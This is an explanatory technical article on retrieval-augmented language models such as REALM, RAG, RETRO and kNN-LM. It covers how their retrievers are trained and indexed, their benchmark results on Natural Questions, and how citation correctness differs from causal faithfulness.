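# Retrieval-augmented language models: REALM, RETRO, Atlas and the evidence on factuality and interpretability

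## What is a retrieval-augmented language model, and what was it meant to improve?

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text in an external collection and uses what it finds to make its predictions. An ordinary language model uses only its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval adds a datastore, which is the text collection and its search index, and a retriever, which scores the passages in the datastore against the input and selects a few. A language model called the reader then makes predictions from the input and the selected passages. Much of the early work centred on REALM (Google Research, 2020), RETRO (DeepMind, 2021) and Atlas (Meta, 2022).

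Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn by predicting tokens hidden during training. In next-word prediction, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In masked-word prediction, the hidden token can be anywhere in the text, and the model receives the words on both sides of it. A common score for next-word prediction is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

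### Facts in the weights

This kind of training teaches a model facts as well as grammar. *REALM* (Chang and Guu, 2020), a blog post about the system, gives the example "Einstein was a __-born scientist". To fill the gap with "German", a model needs to have stored something about Einstein's birthplace. Knowledge held in the weights is called parametric knowledge, and a model that answers from it without looking anything up is answering closed-book.

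In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) start from two problems with storing facts in a neural network. It is hard to determine which facts the network holds, or where it holds them. Its size also limits how much it can hold, so covering more facts means training a larger model, which can be prohibitively slow or expensive. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), who introduced RETRO in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, also argue that regularly retraining a large model on new data costs too much, whereas updating a datastore is orders of magnitude cheaper.

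Chang and Guu use another fill-in-the-blank sentence to show how retrieval could help with this: "We paid twenty __ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop." A closed-book model must have stored which country the palace is in and what currency that country uses, and it must connect the two facts. The task is easier if the retriever supplies a sentence saying that the palace is the London residence of the British monarchy.

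Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) went further in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, arguing that retrieval-augmented models should replace purely parametric ones. The weaknesses they want to fix include factual errors, outputs that are hard to check, and the difficulty of removing a particular text, such as a private or copyrighted one, once a model has trained on it.

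### One question, from datastore to answer

The pipeline is easiest to follow in DPR, a question-answering system slightly simpler than REALM. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built it in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* and trained its retriever and reader separately. One of their example questions is "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?"

The datastore is built long before anyone asks a question. The researchers took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables and lists, and cut the remaining text into blocks of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. This gave 21,015,324 passages. BERT, a Google neural network that learned by predicting masked words, then turned each passage into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Related texts are meant to get vectors that lie close together.

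When the question arrives, a second BERT network turns it into a vector of the same length. The relevance score of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is the inner product of their vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Here $E_Q$ and $E_P$ are the question network and the passage network. Nothing guarantees at the outset that a high score means a useful passage; the two networks have to learn it. For each training question there is a passage $p^+$ that contains the answer and a set of passages $p^-_j$ that do not, and training minimises

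$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The loss falls when the right passage outscores the wrong ones, and the choice of wrong passages matters a good deal. Karpukhin and colleagues mostly used passages that answered other questions, and these are easy to reject. When they added one passage per question that shared many of the question's words but lacked the answer, the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages rose from 55.8% to 65.8%.

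Comparing the question's vector with all 21 million passage vectors would be slow, so the system uses approximate nearest-neighbour search. An index organises the vectors in advance so that each search examines only a small part of them, though it sometimes misses a close one. With this index, DPR handled 995 questions a second and returned 100 passages for each. Computing the passage vectors took about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index took another 8.5 hours. Any change to the passage network makes the stored vectors out of date, which is a problem for REALM because its retriever keeps changing during training.

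For the question about England and Ireland, the top passage comes from the Wikipedia article "Irish Sea". The retrieved passages then go to the reader, which is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from them in proportion. The reader processes the question together with each passage, so attention can relate the words of one to the words of the other. This would be far too slow for 21 million passages but is practical for a hundred. The reader scores each passage and, within it, scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer. The output is the best span from the best passage, which here should be "Irish Sea". This reader can only copy spans, while later ones, including those of RETRO and Atlas, generate text.

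### Matching words or matching meanings

Word-matching search, the older method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. It runs on an inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word, and its standard formula is BM25. BM25 failed on this question because its top result was a passage about British Cycling, a sports body, that mentions "England" and "Ireland" several times. Embedding search found the Irish Sea, even though the passage does not contain the phrase "body of water".

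BM25 can also do better than embedding search. For the question "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", BM25 found a passage naming the actor, because "Thoros of Myr" is a rare string and an exact match is nearly decisive. Embedding search returned the biography of a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

In 2020, retrieval with embeddings generally outperformed keyword search. On Natural Questions (described in the next part), an answer appeared among DPR's top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on only one of five datasets, SQuAD, whose annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so tended to reuse its words. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), reported that methods built on pretrained language models dominated the top results in a major retrieval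 competition.

Results still conflict on whether embedding retrievers are better than BM25. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of retrieval for AI research agents, BM25 consistently beat embedding retrievers built on large language models. An earlier benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, found the opposite. Document length probably explains part of the difference, because the *SAGE* documents are longer and their evidence is more scattered, and a single vector represents such texts poorly. Single-vector retrieval may also have a more basic problem. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that it runs into theoretical limits even on extremely simple queries, and that these limits remain even when the vectors are optimised directly on the test set. So we can't assume that the retriever will find what the language model needs.

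### Natural Questions and exact match

Most of the early evidence comes from one dataset, *Natural Questions*. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built it from real Google queries of at least eight words, and paired each with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. Annotators marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and where possible a short answer inside it. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". The public release has 307,373 training examples. Annotators found a short answer or a yes or no for only 36% of the questions.

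Work on retrieval uses a harder version, often called NaturalQuestions-Open. It keeps only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens and omits the Wikipedia page, so the system has to find the information itself. This leaves about 79,000 questions for training and 3,610 for testing.

The usual score is exact match, the share of questions for which the output equals a reference answer after minor normalisation. It is easy to compute but crude. A system that answers "black" for Booth's hair gets no credit. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that real queries often have several acceptable answers and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as one. A system that scores 45 may therefore have answered more than 45% of the questions correctly.

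The score is more useful for comparing systems. Guu and colleagues list closed-book results for T5, a Google language model that came in several sizes. Going from 223 million parameters (individual weights) to 11.3 billion raised its exact match on this test from 27.0 to 34.5. That is a modest gain for a model 50 times larger, and a fair illustration of the problem they began with. The score also reflects retrieval quality. In Karpukhin and colleagues' system, switching from BM25 to DPR raised exact match from 32.6 to 41.5.

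### Where the retrieved text enters the model

The model can incorporate the retrieved passages at three points, which Asai and colleagues call input augmentation, intermediate fusion and output interpolation.

Input augmentation adds the retrieved text to the input, and the model then runs as usual. REALM and Atlas use this method. It needs no access to the inside of the model, and *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) gives that as the reason systems built on closed commercial models generally use it. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, now the common name for the practice.) However, every passage takes up room in the input and increases the computation needed to process it.

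In intermediate fusion, which RETRO uses, a separate encoder processes the retrieved text, and extra attention steps feed the result into the reader's inner layers. This design handles large amounts of retrieved text better, but it requires modifying the model and training the new parts, which Asai and colleagues see as a likely obstacle to wide adoption.

Output interpolation leaves the model alone until it has produced its probabilities for the next token. The best-known example, kNN-LM, searches the datastore for contexts similar to the current one and notes which tokens followed them. This gives a second set of probabilities, and the system mixes the two:

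$$p = \lambda\, p_{k\mathrm{NN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\mathrm{LM}}$$

When Borgeaud and colleagues rebuilt kNN-LM for comparison, the best value of $\lambda$ was 0.118, so the retrieved tokens carried about 12% of the weight. kNN-LM works with an existing model and needs no further training. But the model never processes the retrieved text, which limits what it can infer from that text. The datastore also needs a vector for every token, which took 15 terabytes for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens, compared with 215 gigabytes for RETRO's index of the same text.

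The boundaries between the categories are slightly blurred. Asai and colleagues classify a 2020 system named RAG as input augmentation, while Borgeaud and colleagues list it as using cross-attention (attention from one text to another), separately from systems that simply prepend passages.

### What the original papers claimed

Guu and colleagues presented REALM as a "more modular and interpretable" way to capture knowledge, as well as a more accurate one. It is modular because one can replace the datastore without changing the reader. They call it interpretable because each item in the model's external memory is a document that a person can read, and they add that users need to know where an answer came from before they can trust it.

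Borgeaud and colleagues went further and wrote that retrieval makes language models "more factual and interpretable". They argue that one can inspect or alter the retrieved passages. The sentence refers readers to four tables of sample outputs. These samples illustrate the claim, but they cannot show how often a model with retrieval gets its facts right, or how often the displayed passage accounts for the output.

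Both phrases cover several properties, and an answer can have one without the others. Factuality is whether a statement is true. Attribution is whether an identified source supports the statement. Causal faithfulness is whether the source shown caused the model's answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows the difference between truth, attribution and causal faithfulness. A user asks for the capital of Germany. The retriever supplies a document that says it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The answer is true and the citation supports it. Yet the model may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then attached a document that happened to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. A reader could not detect this from the output, because a model that had relied on the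 document would have produced the same text. If the model had instead cited a second document, which says only that Berlin has the best night-life, attribution would also have failed, though the answer would still be true. A model that copies an error from its datastore and cites the source has good attribution and causal faithfulness, but its answer is false.

Under their formal definition, a citation is faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations don't test the causal condition. They use a classifier to judge whether the source implies the claim. As van Dort and Heuss (2026) put it in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, this answers "Could this source support the claim?" but not "Did this source cause the claim?"

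The difference matters more in medicine than in the Berlin example. Van Dort and Heuss give the case of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training data and cites a document that happens to confirm it. A patient who cannot judge the document may assume from the citation that the system consulted it. The difference also matters to whoever maintains the datastore, because correcting or deleting the cited document may not change an answer that came from the weights.

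## How does REALM learn what to retrieve?

During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text, REALM learns what to retrieve by predicting masked words in sentences. It retrieves passages from a datastore of about 13 million Wikipedia passages, and if a passage makes the masked words easier to predict, training raises its score. This method, from Guu and colleagues, doesn't need anyone to mark which passage helps with which sentence, whereas DPR learned from questions that were each paired with a passage containing the answer.

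### A sum over passages

Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the correct output. In pre-training, $x$ is a sentence with words masked and $y$ is the missing words. In fine-tuning, the shorter second stage, $x$ is a question and $y$ its answer. REALM models the prediction as two steps: pick a passage $z$ with probability $p(z \mid x)$, then predict $y$ from the input and the passage together. Since the right passage is unknown, the model adds up the probability of reaching $y$ through each one:

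$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The retriever supplies $p(z \mid x)$. As in DPR, the relevance score $f(x,z)$ is the inner product of an input vector and a passage vector. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{f(x,z')}}$$

The reader computes $p(y \mid z, x)$. Like DPR's reader, it processes the input with one passage at a time. It predicts the masked tokens in pre-training and selects an answer span in fine-tuning.

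Training raises $\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct output. Running the reader on 13 million passages for every example is infeasible, so REALM uses only the $k$ passages with the highest scores, with $k$ set to eight in pre-training and five when it answers questions. This approximation is reasonable if nearly all other passages have a probability close to zero. Ranking passages by probability gives the same order as ranking them by inner product, so approximate nearest-neighbour search can find the top passages quickly.

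### What a training step does to the scores

The reader's term does not depend on the retriever's weights. The gradient with respect to those weights is therefore

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)} \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, \nabla p(z \mid x)$$

Retrieval probabilities add up to 1, so raising one passage's score takes probability from the others. The derivative of the softmax has a term for each effect:

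$$\nabla p(z \mid x) = p(z \mid x)\Big[\nabla f(x,z) - \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)\, \nabla f(x,z')\Big]$$

Putting the second expression into the first and collecting the terms for each passage gives

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_z r(z)\, \nabla f(x,z), \qquad r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z,x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

The weight $r(z)$ determines how strongly the step pushes a passage's score up or down. The denominator $p(y \mid x)$ is the average likelihood of the answer across passages, weighted by each passage's probability. The step pushes a passage's score up when the answer is more likely given that passage than it is on average.

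Suppose there are only three passages:

| Passage | $p(z \mid x)$ | $p(y \mid z,x)$ | Product | $r(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.2 |

The products add up to $p(y \mid x) = 0.30$. Passage A makes the answer twice as likely as the average, so its weight is $(0.6/0.3 - 1) \times 0.2 = +0.2$. Passage C has a weight of −0.2. Passage B has a weight of zero, despite having the highest retrieval probability, because it makes the answer exactly as likely as the average. If a step changed the three scores by these amounts, the retrieval probabilities would become 0.247, 0.505 and 0.248, and $p(y \mid x)$ would rise to 0.324. A real step changes the parameters of the embedding networks, so it also shifts the scores of other passages and other inputs.

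Because of the factor $p(z \mid x)$, training barely raises the score of a useful passage with a retrieval probability of 0.001, however much the passage would help. Guu and colleagues show that when one passage makes the answer certain and all the others make it impossible, the gradient is identical to the one from supervised training with that passage as the label.

The reward depends only on prediction, so a passage can be rewarded for the wrong reason. *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* (Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues, 2021) examined fine-tuning, where any passage containing the answer string counts as a good one. For a question about which president supported the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency, a passage about Richard Nixon's electoral strategy in the South counts as good because it contains his name, even though it doesn't mention the agency. These false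 matches seem to have done little harm to accuracy, since adding passages that human annotators had marked as evidence raised exact match on Natural Questions only from 42.8 to 43.2.

### The warm start

Early in training the embeddings are poor, so the eight passages retrieved from 13 million will almost certainly be irrelevant. The reader then learns to ignore them. Once it does, $p(y \mid z, x)$ is the same for every passage, so $r(z)$ is always zero and the retriever stops learning.

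REALM avoids this by starting with a retriever that already works passably. The method comes from ORQA, which Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) introduced in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. ORQA was the first system to train a retriever and a reader together from questions and answers alone, without marked passages or keyword search. It first trains the retriever on the inverse cloze task, which is to find the passage a given sentence came from among the passages in the training batch. For example, the retriever has to match a sentence saying that "they" are slower than horses but have great stamina to a passage about the gaits of zebras, even though the sentence never mentions zebras.

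ORQA's results suggest that the warm start matters a great deal, although Guu and colleagues did not test REALM without it. ORQA discards a training question when no retrieved passage contains the answer. Lee and colleagues would have expected to discard almost all questions with random embeddings, but they discarded fewer than 10% with the warm start. When they started from two sets of general-purpose language-model embeddings instead, exact match on the Natural Questions development set was 3.2 and 3.6, compared with 31.3 with the inverse cloze task.

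### Choosing what to mask

REALM masks named entities and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", which it finds with a tagger and a pattern for dates. This method is called salient span masking. BERT masks tokens at random, and many of those are easy to predict from the rest of the sentence. For example, an encyclopedia passage would help little in predicting "of" in "the currency __ the UK". With random masking, too few examples teach the retriever to find useful passages. Exact match on the development set fell from 38.2 to 32.3 when random tokens were masked instead, and to 35.3 with random spans of several tokens.

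Some of the masked names and dates still need no outside knowledge. In such cases small accidental differences between irrelevant passages would decide which ones the retriever learns to favour. REALM therefore adds an empty passage, the null document, to the candidates, so that the credit always goes to the same place. The null document also gives a measure of how much a passage helps:

$$\mathrm{RU}(z \mid x) = \log \frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid \varnothing, x)}$$

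This "retrieval utility" rose steadily during pre-training. It predicted later question-answering performance better than the overall likelihood did.

When the training sentences and the datastore both come from Wikipedia, one passage in the datastore contains the original, unmasked sentence, and the reader can copy the missing word from it. The retriever would get a large reward for finding that passage and would learn to look for exact string matches, so REALM excludes it from the candidates.

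Guu and colleagues report no separate test of the null document or of this exclusion. The closest evidence on trivial matches is again from ORQA, where limiting string matching worked better than leaving it unrestricted or trying to eliminate it. Lee and colleagues normally removed the query sentence from its passage in 90% of inverse cloze examples. When they always left it in, exact match fell by 6 points and the results were almost identical to BM25's. When they always removed it, exact match fell by almost 10 points because the retriever never learned that shared words are useful evidence.

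### Keeping the index up to date

Every training step changes the network that produced the stored passage vectors, so REALM runs two jobs in parallel. One trains the model while the other uses a snapshot of the weights to re-embed all 13 million passages and build a new index, which replaces the old one about every 500 steps. The index is slightly out of date between refreshes, but REALM uses it only to pick candidate passages, then recomputes their scores and gradients with the current weights.

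When Guu and colleagues made the index 30 times staler, exact match fell to 28.7, below ORQA's 31.3 on the same questions. Pre-training with a badly outdated index was therefore worse than skipping the pre-training. The retriever had hardly learned anything from it. Before fine-tuning, its top five passages contained the answer for only 15.1% of questions, compared with 13.9% after its warm start and 38.5% when pre-trained with normal index refreshes.

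Refreshing the index takes a lot of computation. Guu and colleagues used 64 of Google's TPU processors for training and another 16 for embedding passages. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, measured how long it takes on more ordinary hardware. With four A100 graphics processors, one rebuild for 24 million Wikipedia passages took six hours, so rebuilding every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a run of 20,000 steps. On a collection of only 68,000 passages, a rebuild took under two minutes. With rebuilding, the right passage came first for 47.8% of queries in that collection, compared with 39.0% without it. REALM stops refreshing after pre-training. During fine-tuning, it freezes the passage network and keeps training only the question network.

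Some later systems avoid the problem by never changing the passage vectors. *CLaRa* (2025) compresses each document into vectors once, freezes them, and trains only the query side and the generator.

### The scores in 2020

On the Natural Questions test set, REALM scored 40.4 on exact match with 330 million parameters. ORQA had scored 33.3 with the same number of parameters, and the closed-book T5-11B had scored 34.5 with 11.3 billion. REALM scored 40.4 when it was pre-trained on news articles and retrieved from Wikipedia, and 39.2 when Wikipedia was used for both.

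ORQA is the cleanest comparison, because the two systems share their fine-tuning setup and differ only in pre-training. The results on the development set separate the effects on the two components:

| Version | Exact match | Answer in top five before fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, ORQA's reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| ORQA's retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
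| ORQA | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Random spans masked | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Random tokens masked | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Index 30 times staler | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Most of REALM's gain over ORQA remains when only the retriever keeps its weights from REALM's pre-training. The reader also improved, scoring 4 points higher than ORQA when paired with ORQA's retriever.

The comparison with T5 is less straightforward. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, list T5-11B at 32.6, slightly below the figure Guu and colleagues cite. Extra training on REALM's salient spans, without retrieval, raised its score to 34.8. A similar model of about the same size reached 35.2. So part of REALM's training method also helps a closed-book model, and REALM leads the best of these models by about 5 points. Exact-match scoring may exaggerate even that lead. Roberts and colleagues checked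 150 T5 answers marked wrong and found that 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing, while another 20 were correct but missing from the references. REALM probably loses fewer points this way because it copies its answers from Wikipedia, where the annotators also found theirs.

Later runs of REALM scored slightly lower. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) got 38.8 in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, and Balachandran and colleagues got 39.4. Balachandran's group then raised its score to 44.8 without changing the model's design, by using exact search, larger batches and the annotated evidence passages, and by giving the reader 100 passages at test time. That gain of 5.4 points is nearly as large as REALM's lead over ORQA, so small differences between systems of this period are weak evidence of which design was better.

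### A retrieval that a person can read

Guu and colleagues illustrate what the retriever had learned with a sentence about how an equilateral triangle is easy to draw with a straightedge and compass "because 3 is a __ prime". The missing word is "Fermat". BERT, which does not use retrieval, assigns it a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-14}$. REALM retrieves a passage stating that 257 is a Fermat prime and that a regular polygon with 257 sides can therefore be constructed with a compass. Given this passage, the reader assigns "Fermat" a probability of 1.0. Over all eight candidate passages, the probability is 0.129.

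It is easy to see why the passage helps, even though it concerns a different number and a different polygon. But the retriever gave it a probability of at most about 0.13, because the total of 0.129 is a sum over passages and this one contributes its full retrieval probability. Training would strongly increase the retrieval score of such a passage. The researchers chose this single example, so it doesn't show whether passage weights explain answers in general.

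### From copied spans to free text

REALM can only answer with a span from a retrieved passage. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original RAG, which kept the sum over passages but replaced the span-copying reader with BART, a model that generates text token by token. An answer now has several tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, so the sum can go in two places.

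RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage accounts for the whole output. It computes the probability of the full text under each passage and then takes the weighted sum:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token takes the sum anew at every token, so different passages can account for different parts of the output:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

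In both, $z$ runs over the top $k$ passages. The two differ, for example, when there are two equally probable passages and an output of two tokens. The first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Under RAG-Sequence the output has a probability of 0.09, because neither passage gives both tokens a high probability. Under RAG-Token it has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

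Lewis and colleagues show this happening when the model writes a quiz clue whose answer is "Hemingway". One retrieved passage mentions *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*, and each gets the most weight when the model begins the title it mentions. After the first token of a title, the weights even out. The model seems to finish the titles using knowledge stored in its parameters, since BART can complete both without any passage.

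RAG also avoids index refreshes. It starts from DPR's retriever, which was already trained on labeled passages, then freezes the passage vectors and trains only the question network and BART. On the Natural Questions test set, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 and RAG-Token 44.1. Freezing the question network as well lowered RAG-Sequence's score on the development set from 44.0 to 41.2. Because RAG generates its answers, it was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a reader that copies spans would score zero.

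Lewis and colleagues tried three versions of REALM's null document in RAG, and none improved performance. On one dataset, the model had learned to retrieve the same few passages whenever retrieval was unlikely to help, so ordinary passages already served the null document's purpose. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, the retriever collapsed and returned the same passages for every input. The generator learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone. REALM's warm start is meant to prevent this, but here the collapse occurred even with a good starting retriever. Lewis and colleagues suggest that stories may need less factual knowledge, or that long outputs give the retriever a weaker signal.

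### Passages outside the top k

REALM and RAG compute the gradient only over the retrieved candidates. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, object that this adjusts the weights of passages already selected and does not directly teach the model which ones to select. Their method samples a set of passages at random according to their scores, so lower-ranked passages are sometimes included, and rewards sets that lead to good predictions. They used it to train a model that picks passages from 32 BM25 results, and it beat training with the top-$k$ sum on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

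The objection is right about the gradient, but REALM's results show that training can still improve retrieval indirectly. All passages share one embedding network, so an update that raises one passage's score also raises the scores of similar passages, and the next index refresh can bring them into the top $k$. This is presumably how the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages rose from 13.9% to 38.5%.

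Correcting the approximation has brought modest gains so far. Cao and colleagues, who also argue that the top-$k$ sum biases the gradients, added a second retriever that sees the correct answer during training and proposes passages. Exact match rose from 50.5 to 51.1 on Natural Questions and from 72.8 to 75.2 on TriviaQA. The 50.5 baseline used RAG's 2020 objective with a newer retriever and a 7-billion-parameter generator. Atlas had already compared several other losses for the retriever.

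*Revela* (2025) trains its retriever without a top-$k$ search. It predicts each next token using the other documents in the training batch, and the retriever's similarity scores determine how much attention each document gets. As in REALM, the retriever learns from whether one text helps predict another.

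## How does RETRO use a datastore of trillions of tokens?

RETRO can use a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens because it retrieves only once for every 64 tokens of text and never trains its retriever. The datastore holds hundreds of times more text than the Wikipedia datastores of REALM and RAG. RETRO's closest predecessor, kNN-LM, also retrieves while predicting running text, but does so for every token.

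### One lookup per token

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built the kNN-LM datastore by running a trained language model once over a text collection and storing an entry for each token. The entry's key is the vector the model computed for the preceding text, and its value is that token.

To predict the next token $y$ after a text $x$, the model computes the vector $f(x)$ and retrieves the set $\mathcal{N}$ of 1,024 entries whose keys $k_i$ are closest to it. Each entry votes for its own token $v_i$, and closer entries count for more:

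$$p_{k\mathrm{NN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k_i, v_i) \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[v_i = y]\; e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ respectively. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the best $\lambda$ was 0.25.

One test sentence describes a singer's first operatic role, "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The language model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. The datastore contained a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, including Bizet's *Carmen*, and the retrieved entries together gave the word a probability of 0.624. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the combined probability is $0.25 \times 0.624 + 0.75 \times 0.167 \approx 0.28$.

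Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the datastore held only text that the model had already trained on. In another experiment, a model that had trained on 100 million tokens used retrieval from a datastore of 3 billion tokens and reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for the same model trained on all 3 billion. Looking text up could therefore work better than training on it for next-word prediction.

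kNN-LM is difficult to scale because each key consists of 1,024 numbers, which take a lot of storage. At the rate of 15 terabytes for Wikipedia, it would need about 6.6 petabytes for 1.75 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues give 93 terabytes for RETRO. This comparison is somewhat unfair to kNN-LM because it assumes uncompressed vectors. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed the keys in their search index to 64 bytes each, which would reduce storage for Wikipedia to about 256 gigabytes, close to RETRO's 215. But RETRO's vectors can be compressed too, and it needs only one for every 64 tokens.

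RETRO and kNN-LM perform about equally well with the same datastore. When Borgeaud and colleagues retrieved from Wikipedia with both, test perplexity on WikiText-103 was 18.97 for RETRO and 19.54 for their version of kNN-LM, compared with 22.96 without retrieval. RETRO's main advantage is that its datastore can grow much larger.

### Chunks, neighbours and continuations

The text in RETRO's datastore comes from MassiveText, a DeepMind collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and computer code. The system cuts this text into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT computes a vector for each token in a chunk, and the average of these vectors is the chunk's key. The value is the chunk itself, called the neighbour, and the 64 tokens that follow it in its document, called the continuation.

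The continuation matters more than the neighbour itself. The neighbour resembles text the model has already processed, while the continuation may resemble the text it must predict next. In a test with a 247-million-parameter model, neighbours alone gave 22% of the improvement from retrieval, and continuations alone gave 56%.

RETRO splits each training sequence of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks and, for each chunk, retrieves the two entries whose keys are closest to the chunk's BERT vector. One search of 2 trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds. That is fast enough for generating text, where one search serves 64 tokens, but too slow to run during training. Because BERT is frozen, each search always returns the same result, so the researchers could run all the searches in advance and save the neighbours with the training data. NVIDIA's *RETRO Model*, the documentation for a later implementation,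 describes the same order: build the chunk database, embed and index it, find neighbours for every training sample, then train the model.

Since the datastore contains the training text, the closest match to a training chunk would usually be that same chunk, and its continuation would be the text the model has to predict. RETRO therefore discards every neighbour from the same document as the training sequence, much as REALM excludes the passage containing the original sentence. This filter does not remove copies of the text in other documents, so some overlap remains.

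### Keeping prediction left to right

A small transformer, the neighbour encoder, processes each neighbour together with its continuation. Its attention is bidirectional because the retrieved text is already complete. The encoder also attends to the chunk that prompted the search, so it can encode the same passage differently for different inputs.

The main model receives the result through chunked cross-attention. Let $h_t$ be the main model's vector at position $t$, and let $E_u$ be the encoded neighbours of chunk $u$. Then

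$$h_t \leftarrow \mathrm{CA}(h_t, E_u) \quad \text{for } t = 64u, \dots, 64u + 63$$

The operation $\mathrm{CA}$ is attention from position $t$ to every token in the encoded neighbours. RETRO applies it at every third layer. Applying it only once, in the middle of the network, worked almost as well in a small model, and applying it at every layer made the results worse.

At position $t$, the model has processed tokens 1 to $t$ and predicts token $t+1$. The alignment is therefore shifted by one:

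| Positions | Neighbours used | Tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–63 | none | 2–64 |
| 64–127 | those of chunk 1 | 65–128 |
| 128–191 | those of chunk 2 | 129–192 |
| 192–255 | those of chunk 3 | 193–256 |

At position 63, the model has to predict token 64. It can't use the neighbours of chunk 1 yet, because the search that found them used the whole chunk, including token 64, so they could reveal the answer. From position 64 to position 127, the whole of chunk 1 is known, and the model can use its neighbours to help predict tokens 65 to 128, which make up chunk 2. At position 128, chunk 2 is complete, and the model switches to the neighbours of chunk 2.

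No prediction therefore depends on a later token, so RETRO can generate text in the usual way, pausing to search after every 64 tokens. Each position attends directly to the neighbours of only one chunk, which keeps the computation proportional to the amount of retrieved text. The neighbours of earlier chunks can still affect a prediction, because the main model's ordinary attention carries information forward. Token 200, for example, can depend on the neighbours of chunks 1, 2 and 3.

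Because RETRO's chunks are fixed at 64 tokens, a shorter prompt never completes one and so triggers no retrieval. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, solved this by padding the prompt on the left until it fills a chunk. They also allowed retrieval more often than every 64 tokens, which keeps the neighbours relevant but takes more computation.

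### What a frozen retriever makes possible, and what it costs

Refreshing the index during training, as REALM does, would be impractical at RETRO's scale. The training datastore holds 600 billion tokens, or more than 9 billion chunks. At the speed Cao and colleagues measured on four graphics processors, rebuilding the index would take over three months. RETRO keeps its retriever frozen, so the text has to be embedded only once.

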